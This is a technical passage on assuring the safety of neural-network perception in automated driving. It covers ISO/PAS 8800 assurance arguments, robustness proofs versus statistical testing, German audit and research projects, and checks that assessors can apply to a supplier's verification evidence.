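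TRAITS also compared three ways of correcting an unsafe proposal. If the network proposes accelerating when only braking at 3 to 8 m/s² is safe, replacement substitutes a safe action, such as full braking at 8 m/s². Projection chooses the safe action closest to the proposal, which is braking at 3 m/s². Masking restricts the network to the safe range before it chooses an action. When the layer rejects an action, a search method can construct a sequence of events that leads to the forbidden state, and developers can train the network on it. Althoff found this search about 100 times faster than conventional optimisation on larger problems.

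The guarantees depend on a correct model of the machine. The project developed a variant that needs no such model, but its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. The researchers tested this variant on a mobile robot that had to avoid a moving obstacle.

The project made little progress on automotive use. The final report includes a picture of a test drive with the university's research car, EDGAR, but no measurements from the drive. The work on autonomous ships produced more, including a public set of route-planning benchmarks. The project also led to a start-up called aiina.

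The main advantage for a supplier is that only the safety layer needs certification. The developer can retrain the network without repeating the proof, whereas a robustness proof no longer applies once the weights change. However, this advantage applies to networks that choose actions. In the braking example, the layer needs the distance to the obstacle as input. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, the layer treats the road as empty, and its proof that driving on is safe holds only for an empty road. A supplier of a pedestrian detector therefore cannot use TRAITS in place of evidence about the detector itself.

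### The audit project of the German BSI, ZF and TÜV

In the AIMobilityAuditPrep project, the BSI, the car parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik developed 50 requirements for auditing AI in vehicles. The BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), dated 15 December, presents the final results. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues explain how the partners derived the requirements from existing standards, and try out three of the requirements on a traffic-sign classifier.

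Each requirement has a grade for each of the ISO 26262 risk levels, ASIL A to D. All three published examples are "highly recommended" at every level. Alagarswamy and colleagues translate the lowest grade, "o", as "not recommended", but in ISO 26262 it means no recommendation for or against. ISO 26262 gives formal verification of software units this grade at ASIL A and B, so an assessor who relied on their translation could wrongly conclude that the standard advises against it.

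The audit has three steps: choosing and justifying the parameters, describing the procedure, and giving a pass or fail verdict. The procedure uses measurements, documents or both. The network was a ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The partners had trained it on 43 classes of German traffic signs, using only unaltered images.

| Requirement, in paraphrase | Procedure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
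| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy on 2,580 images with simulated heavy rain; required: more than 90% | About 79%; fail |
| The same | Accuracy under an adversarial attack; required: more than 90% | About 21%; fail |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Inspection of documents, code and data | Pass |
| Explanations of the model's decisions support a comparison with the intended behaviour | Heatmaps for 60 images of each class | Pass |

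Alagarswamy and colleagues apply the term "worst-case error" to a difficult condition that they select and then test. Such a test does not establish the worst case over a domain, which would require a proof or an exhaustive test. The rain result is the average accuracy under one kind of simulated rain, and accuracy could be lower in other rain.

The attack comes closer to the mathematical meaning of robustness because it searches for the most damaging change to each image. Every successful attack is a counterexample, so at most 21% of the images can have a valid robustness proof for the same set of changes. If the network had kept 92% accuracy under this attack, the audit would have passed it, although a stronger attack might have pushed the accuracy below 90%. Only proofs for more than 90% of the images would rule that out.

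The attack had a budget of 0.3. If this is a limit for each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker could change every value by up to 76 brightness levels, which anybody would notice. The result is weak evidence about changes of two levels. Alagarswamy and colleagues add that attacks on the physical sign, such as stickers, are a greater threat than changes to the digital image. This also limits how much a proof about small, independent pixel changes would contribute to an audit.

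The heatmaps showed that the classifier relied mostly on the centre of the image, where the sign is. It passed this check even though it failed in the rain and under attack, so sensible heatmaps for clean images are not evidence of robustness.

A supplier could use proofs to meet the worst-case requirement as worded. The parameters would be a set of images, a tolerance and a minimum share of images with a proven label, and the procedure would be to run a sound verification tool. The published audit does not do this. Alagarswamy and colleagues mention Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 only as background on assessing robustness. The project report contains the other 47 requirements, so an assessor can check there whether any mentions formal methods.

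The partners chose traffic signs partly because the task is simple to audit, and they assumed that the system would rate no higher than ASIL A. The trade publication B2B Cyber Security describes the follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, as an effort to develop specific test criteria and recommendations for automated driving. How the project treats formal methods is unconfirmed. The German BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* calls the first project's results a step towards a Technical Guideline. If that guideline set a pass mark for robustness, it would probably influence suppliers more than a research report does.

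### VDE-AR-E 2842-61

Germany also has its own document on developing trustworthy AI systems, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, an application rule from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering. It covers "autonomous/cognitive systems" in general, so it applies beyond cars. The rail project safe.trAIn used Part 2 as a basis for trust in autonomous systems. Like an ISO standard, the rule binds a supplier only if a contract or a law refers to it.

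According to Validas, the rule sets out structured procedures, quality criteria and test methods for assessing an AI system's reliability and performance. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the supplier to justify that the chosen AI technology can fulfil the safety requirements, but does not specify how to do so. A supplier who finds this too vague could use the German rule to choose methods and metrics, then cite the results as evidence under ISO/PAS 8800.

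The phrase "test methods" suggests that those methods may not include formal verification, but a vendor's summary is too brief to settle the point. Before citing the rule in a contract as a reason to demand proofs, both parties should check whether the relevant passage is a requirement, a recommendation or a permission.

### A comparison with rail

From January 2022 to March 2025, the safe.trAIn project developed a safety case for a driverless regional train. Otto von Guericke Universität Magdeburg led its work package on verifying AI functions. According to the university's *safe.trAIn*, the team began with a survey that included formal methods. They found that many existing tools were hard to integrate into safety work because they did not link their results to the requirements and the safety case. Formal descriptions of the environment were also missing. The team then produced metrics,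 a way of dividing the input space into regions, and targeted tests of the critical regions.

Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, name the five pillars of the project's argument: adapted development processes, redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, testing, and monitoring during operation. The project's safety target helps explain why proofs about networks are not included. The target allows the system to fail in 1% of the cases where it has to react, and about 300 independent tests without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence.

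Thomas and Conrad expect an individual machine learning component to reach only low safety integrity, so the rest of the system has to compensate, for example through a conventional component that checks the network's output. The train project and TRAITS thus both rely heavily on safeguards around the network, although only TRAITS proves anything about those safeguards.

### Research and production since 2022

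German research has moved towards formal proofs. The Munich group behind TRAITS also develops CORA, one of the tools in the 2025 verification competition, and Ladner's work on zonotopes comes from the same university.

The large industry projects have instead made the safety argument more formal and its evidence more quantitative, while the evidence about the perception network still comes mainly from tests and metrics. Monitoring has also become more prominent. STTech's *Verbundvorhaben SafeWahr* (2025) is the final report on a 2021–2024 project that aimed to make autonomous vehicles safe enough for release and series production by continuously monitoring their perception in real time.

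No German production vehicle is publicly known to have a formal robustness proof of its perception network in its safety case. Carmakers rarely publish safety cases, so some may use such proofs internally. Germany has no established pass mark for the tolerance, the number of images or the acceptable share of inconclusive results, so a supplier who wants to submit a proof will have to agree all three with the carmaker and the assessor.

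## Placing a proof in the assurance argument and judging it

After the supplier, the carmaker and the assessor have agreed on a tolerance, a set of images and a pass mark, the supplier still has to show how the proofs support a claim about the car. Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the assurance argument, Annex B gives an example, and Clause 15 covers confidence in the tools.

### Categories of evidence

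Sub-clause 8.5.2 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers categories of evidence. The best public guide to what these may be is *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022), written at Fraunhofer IKS while ISO was drafting the specification. Burton proposed that ISO/PAS 8800 refer to a causal model, which traces how causes such as poor training data lead to errors in the network and then to hazardous behaviour. Sub-clause 6.7 of the published document contains causal models. It is unconfirmed whether 8.5.2 also uses Burton's four categories of evidence, so an assessor should compare them with the licensed text.

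| Burton's category | Examples | Possible role of a proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | Tests on a representative sample | None |
| Insufficiencies in the model | Error distribution, robustness, response to difficult conditions | Direct evidence of local robustness |
| Operation-time measures | Plausibility checks, a redundant sensor | A certificate calculated while driving |
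| Design-time measures | Better training data, a different architecture | A comparison before and after the change |

Burton places formal verification in the category on model insufficiencies, but also lists "robustness certificates" as an operation-time measure for a pedestrian detector. The car would then check whether the label for each new image is provably stable, and treat an uncertified label with caution. Interval bounds require little enough computation to make this conceivable, but a certified label can still be wrong.

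Burton starts from a safety contract of the kind used in KI Absicherung, with assumptions A about the input and a guarantee G about the output. Since nobody can practically prove that a network fulfils the contract for every input, Burton replaces it with a probability:

P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC,

where AC is the acceptance criterion. The supplier has to infer this inequality from the evidence, and Burton calls the remaining step a "leap of faith" that good evidence keeps as small as possible. One category is rarely enough. If tests show a hazardous error in one of 1,000 cases and a monitor catches 90% of those errors, for example, one in 10,000 remains, and the supplier needs evidence for both figures.

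### Quantitative targets and qualitative arguments

Sub-clause 8.6 covers the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. According to O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a talk for the certification company exida, functional safety engineers traditionally analyse hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively. A neural network does not fit this division, because engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular weights and code coverage reveals little about what the network has learned. The assurance argument therefore has to rely more on measurements of the network's behaviour.

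O'Brien quotes a note to 12.3.3 of ISO/PAS 8800 that the analysis of requirements for machine learning "relies on statistical tests". A note cannot contain a requirement, so this one does not oblige suppliers to use statistics or prevent them from using proofs. But it supports the earlier reading that the drafters mainly had statistical evidence in mind.

Robustness proofs need both quantitative and qualitative reasoning. The supplier can compare the share of images with a proof against a target, but deciding whether the permitted changes resemble anything on the road takes some judgement. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) warn in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* that fixed thresholds for a component can create false confidence when their effect on the whole system is unclear. They want safety, AI and domain experts to judge the evidence together and document their reasons. A target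 such as "at least 90% certified" therefore needs a written explanation of why 80% would be too low and 99% is unnecessary.

### Annex B and assurance claim points

In ISO's August 2024 draft, the informative Annex B has two parts, an argument pattern for supervised machine learning and a part on assurance claim points. An assurance claim point marks a place in the argument where the reader needs a reason to trust one of the argument's elements. The draft gives one example each for an assumption (ACP-A2), an inference (ACP-S1) and an item of evidence (ACP-E5).

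*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses the same device, drawn as black squares. In AMLAS, test results support the claim that the model meets its safety requirements, while the claim points lead to separate arguments about the quality of the data and of the training process. This separation is also useful for proofs, because the main argument can state that the tool proved 900 properties and a claim point can lead to a separate argument that the tool can be trusted.

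### An argument fragment

Suppose a small classifier receives 64-by-64-pixel crops from the front camera and labels each one "pedestrian" or "background". According to the vehicle's hazard analysis, the car may brake late if camera noise changes the label from "pedestrian" to "background". Noise here means the difference between two recordings of the same still scene.

| Element | Content |
| --- | --- |
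| Top claim, G1 | Within the ODD, camera noise does not create an unreasonable risk of late braking |
| Strategy, S1 | Argue separately about ordinary noise and about faint patterns that the tests may not contain |
| Claim, G2 | Ordinary noise removes the label "pedestrian" from fewer than one in 1,000 crops |
| Evidence, E1 | The supplier added recorded noise to 10,000 independently sampled pedestrian crops; three lost the label |
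| Claim, G3 | For at least 88% of pedestrian crops, no change of up to three brightness levels per value can remove the label |
| Evidence, E2 | A verification tool proved this for 900 of 1,000 independently sampled pedestrian crops |
| Assumption, A1 | On the road, noise changes no value in a crop by more than three levels |
| Assumption, A2 | The sampled crops represent the pedestrians in the ODD |
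| Evidence, E3 | The supplier evaluated the verification tool under Clause 15 |

For each certified crop x, the proved property is

for all x′ with |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ 3/255 for every j: f_pedestrian(x′) > f_background(x′).

E1 supports G2 with more than 95% confidence, because if the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be three or fewer losses only about 1% of the time.

A1 connects the disturbance set to conditions on the road. It is a demanding assumption because all 12,288 values in a crop have to stay within the limit at once. If one value in 10,000 exceeded three levels, and the values varied independently, only 29% of crops would satisfy A1. The supplier should therefore count the crops that violate A1, not the individual pixels. If 3,000 independent pairs of recordings contain no violation, the supplier can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of crops violate A1. The recordings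 also have to cover the conditions in which sensors are noisiest, such as heat and darkness. This evidence should be attached to the claim point for A1.

The claim point for S1 has to justify the step from G2 and G3 to G1. This requires reasons for accepting one lost label in 1,000 and for tolerating that up to 12% of crops have no guarantee against unfamiliar patterns, and the table gives neither. A braking function that remembers a pedestrian through several missed frames could help justify both. Cheng and colleagues found with their enlarged boxes that a diagram can look complete while a necessary claim is missing.

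### Confidence in the verification tool

E3 supports the claim point for E2. Judging by its title, sub-clause 15.5 of ISO/PAS 8800 applies to verification tools, since it covers tools that support the AI safety life cycle, while 15.4 covers development frameworks. According to Validas, the tool-confidence principles in Clause 11 of ISO 26262-8 apply directly here. The chip manufacturer Renesas explains that users derive a tool confidence level (TCL) by rating the tool's possible impact on safety and how likely they are to detect its errors.

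A false proof could leave a hazard in the car, so a verification tool has a safety impact. If nobody checks its proofs, ISO 26262 leads to tool confidence level 3 (TCL3), which has the most demanding qualification. If an independent second tool repeats every proof, the supplier can argue that the second tool would very probably detect an error, which would justify TCL1, where no qualification is needed. If a tool does need qualification, the supplier can validate it partly on problems with planted counterexamples, like those on which two competition tools reported false proofs.

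According to ISO's summary, ISO/PAS 8800 excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. It would therefore offer none for a verifier that used a trained network to decide which neurons to split first. This would matter little if the network affected only the order of the splits, because the bounds would still be sound.

The tool evaluation should also cover the scripts that write the property files. Suppose the classifier divides its input values by 0.25 before the first layer, and the supplier verifies the part of the network after this step. A change of three brightness levels is 3/255 before the division and 12/255 after it. If the script leaves the limit at 3/255, the tool will correctly prove robustness to changes of only 0.75 levels. A second verifier would confirm the same wrong property, so somebody has to check the files against the safety requirement.

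### What 900 certified images establish

The 900 results in E2 are theorems about 900 crops. Because the supplier drew all 1,000 crops independently from the same population, they also support an estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval for the certified share is approximately

0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000),

or about 88 to 92%. The interval describes the share of pedestrian crops that this tool would certify with these settings and this time limit. It is not a proof over the ODD. Even if the tool certified all 1,000, up to 0.3% of the population could still lack a proof at the same level of confidence.

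The other 100 crops may not fail on the road. Suppose the tool found counterexamples for 40 and timed out on 60. Then between 90% and 96% of the sample is actually robust. A counterexample shows that a damaging pattern exists, but camera noise may almost never produce it, which is why E1 can show a loss rate below 0.1% for the same classifier.

Independence matters as much as the number of images. If the 1,000 crops came from 50 pedestrians with 20 nearly identical frames each, the sample would carry little more information than 50 crops, and the interval would span about 17 percentage points instead of four. Engineers picked the 500 critical images in the earlier examples by hand, so these images are not a random sample of any population. The supplier can report how many of them have proofs but cannot calculate such an interval.

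### The case for relying mainly on statistics

The strongest practical precedent for statistical evidence is the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, written by engineers from BMW, exida, the consultancy Eracons and the Technical University of Munich, describes this framework, which underpinned the system's regulatory approval.

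They argue that no perception system can meet a requirement with certainty. If a system must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre, enough testing will always find a violation. The important questions are how often violations occur and how they affect the car.

Measuring this only by driving finished cars would take a large fleet many years, a problem they call the "approval trap". Their way out is to measure the components and calculate the rest. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The estimated miss probabilities are p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002, since the method allows for failures that the sample did not happen to contain. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to react with probability

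p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011.

Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as much data.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that dense spray blinds all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000. The true failure probability would then be about ten times the estimate, but a sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case. The BMW framework therefore treats independence as a first approximation and includes a separate analysis of dependent performance.

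Failure rates also depend on where the car drives. O'Brien calculates the rate for an operating domain O as

λ_O = Σ λ(x) p_O(x),

where λ(x) is the failure rate in context x and p_O(x) is how often that context occurs. If a detector fails in 0.05% of cases in clear weather, 0.2% in rain and 1% in fog, its overall rate is 0.175% in a region with 70% clear weather, 20% rain and 10% fog. With 50% clear weather and 30% fog, the rate doubles to 0.365% although the network is the same. Burton adds that nobody can fully characterise the true distribution for automated driving, so any measured rate is an approximation.

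### The case for proof where tests leave gaps

A proof holds regardless of how often each disturbance occurs. Suppose a software update changes how the camera compresses images and adds the same faint pattern to every frame. The 10,000 noise tests in E1 did not contain this pattern, so their failure rate may no longer apply. The 900 proofs still apply if the pattern stays within three levels, which is an assurance random tests could not have provided.

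The best reply is that an acceptance criterion is a probability, and proofs are a poor way to establish one. The certified share puts the rate of lost labels at no more than about 12%, plus the small share of crops that violate A1, while the 10,000 tests put it below 0.1% for the noise they sampled. Proofs of this kind cannot replace the tests until the certified share is very close to 100%. The stop-sign and steering cases also suggest that for weather, rather than noise, the doubtful step is usually whether the disturbance set matches conditions on the road.

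Statistical evidence and robustness verification can also be combined to support a single reliability claim, as Dong and colleagues (2021) do in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, consider that approach practical but note that engineers have to build and validate its models by hand, and that it concentrates on evidence from before deployment.

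### Fränzle's proposal

In *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, Fränzle suggests formally verifying the driving function instead of the network. The verification problem combines a statistical guarantee about how well the network generalises from its data, the system's architecture, and physical constraints such as how fast objects can move. Conventional safety mechanisms then keep the car safe despite its imperfect perception system.

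In an invented example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead. With the half-second delay and the braking rate from the TRAITS example, the car needs 19 metres to stop after a detection. That leaves 11 metres, or 0.79 seconds, in which a camera running at 30 frames per second records at least 23 frames. One can therefore use a formal model to prove that the car stops in time if the network detects the pedestrian in any one of those 23 frames and the car retains the detection. The proof involves a few physical variables, so it is far easier than a proof about 12,288 pixel values.

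The difficulty is the statistical input. If the network misses 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of 23 misses in a row is 10⁻⁴⁶. Nobody should believe that figure, because misses can cluster, as with the stop signs. If the network never detects one pedestrian in 1,000, the car fails to stop for one in 1,000, even though the miss rate per frame is well below 1%. The model also has to describe the world correctly, and this one does not cover a child who steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead.

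Fränzle's published abstract gives no experimental results, so the method has yet to be shown to work on a realistic system. The best argument for it is that the formal model identifies which statistic to collect. In the example, the supplier needs the rate of complete misses over an approach. A team that looked only at the network might have measured the per-frame miss rate, which is less useful.

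For the pedestrian classifier, tests are better evidence of how often noise removes a label, proofs are better evidence of whether an unfamiliar faint pattern could remove one, and a model of the braking function is better evidence of whether a lost label matters. If the supplier can afford only one of the three, it should choose the tests, because without them it has no failure rate to compare with the acceptance criterion.

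### An assessor's checks

Sub-clause 8.7 covers the evaluation of the assurance argument. A useful tool for this is the "defeater" from Assurance 2.0, the method on which Chen and colleagues build. A defeater is an explicit counterargument that the supplier must either answer or accept as a residual risk. Writing defeaters down counteracts the tendency to collect only favourable evidence. Five defeaters are worth raising against any robustness proof.

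**The supplier chose the disturbance size because the tool could handle it.** Typical signs are a round number that isn't based on measurements, or a required limit that fell from three levels to one after the first verification run. The assessor should ask for the date and source of the limit and for the share of crops certified at several disturbance sizes. If the tool certifies 97% of crops at one level, 90% at three and 35% at four, and the recorded noise reaches four, the supplier needs a strong justification for choosing three.

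**The totals leave out timeouts.** If 1,000 crops produce 900 proofs, 40 counterexamples and 60 timeouts, a supplier who divides 900 by 940 reports 96% instead of 90%. An assessor can spot this if the proofs and counterexamples don't add up to the sample size. The omission is harder to spot if the supplier replaced each timed-out crop with a new one until the sample reached 1,000 again. The assessor can detect this by comparing the tool's logs with a list of crops that the supplier chose before the first run.

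**The property has no connection to a hazard.** A link is missing if the argument leads from the proof only to the claim that "the network is robust". For instance, a proof that empty background stays classified as "background" may support a claim about needless braking, but not one about missed pedestrians. An assessor can quickly check for the link by asking what the car would do if the property were false. According to Hawkins's restatement of ISO/PAS 8800, each refined AI safety requirement shall trace either to an allocated safety requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of the system's insufficiencies. A robustness requirement without any such trace does not conform.

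**The verified model differs from the one in the car.** The clearest sign is a checksum mismatch between the verified and deployed files. Other signs are a different number format, a missing preprocessing step, or the use of a small "student" network that the supplier trained to imitate the deployed network because the deployed one was too large to verify. Annex G.7 of the August 2024 draft covers such differences, and Hawkins restates a binding requirement to identify differences between the development and target environments and evaluate their impact on safety.

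In Dong and colleagues' terms, applying the proof to the deployed model is a "substitution", which replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one. The supplier has to justify the equivalence, and matching labels on 1,000 test crops would not be enough. If the verified and deployed models' scores provably differ by no more than δ for every input in the set, the lead of "pedestrian" over "background" differs by no more than 2δ, so any proof with a margin larger than 2δ also holds for the deployed model.

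**The supplier retrained the network and kept the old proofs.** The verification logs are then older than the weights or contain the checksum of an earlier version. ISO/PAS 8800 covers periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument (14.5) and retraining, revalidation and reapproval (14.8.3), so the assessor should expect a procedure that triggers new proofs.

Repeating the proofs on the same crops can still mislead. If the supplier added the 40 crops with counterexamples to the training data, the new network may be robust on those 40 without being much better on others. The certified share could then rise from 90% to 94% with all 940 proofs valid, but the sample would no longer represent pedestrians the network has not seen. The supplier has to draw a fresh sample to estimate the new share for the population.
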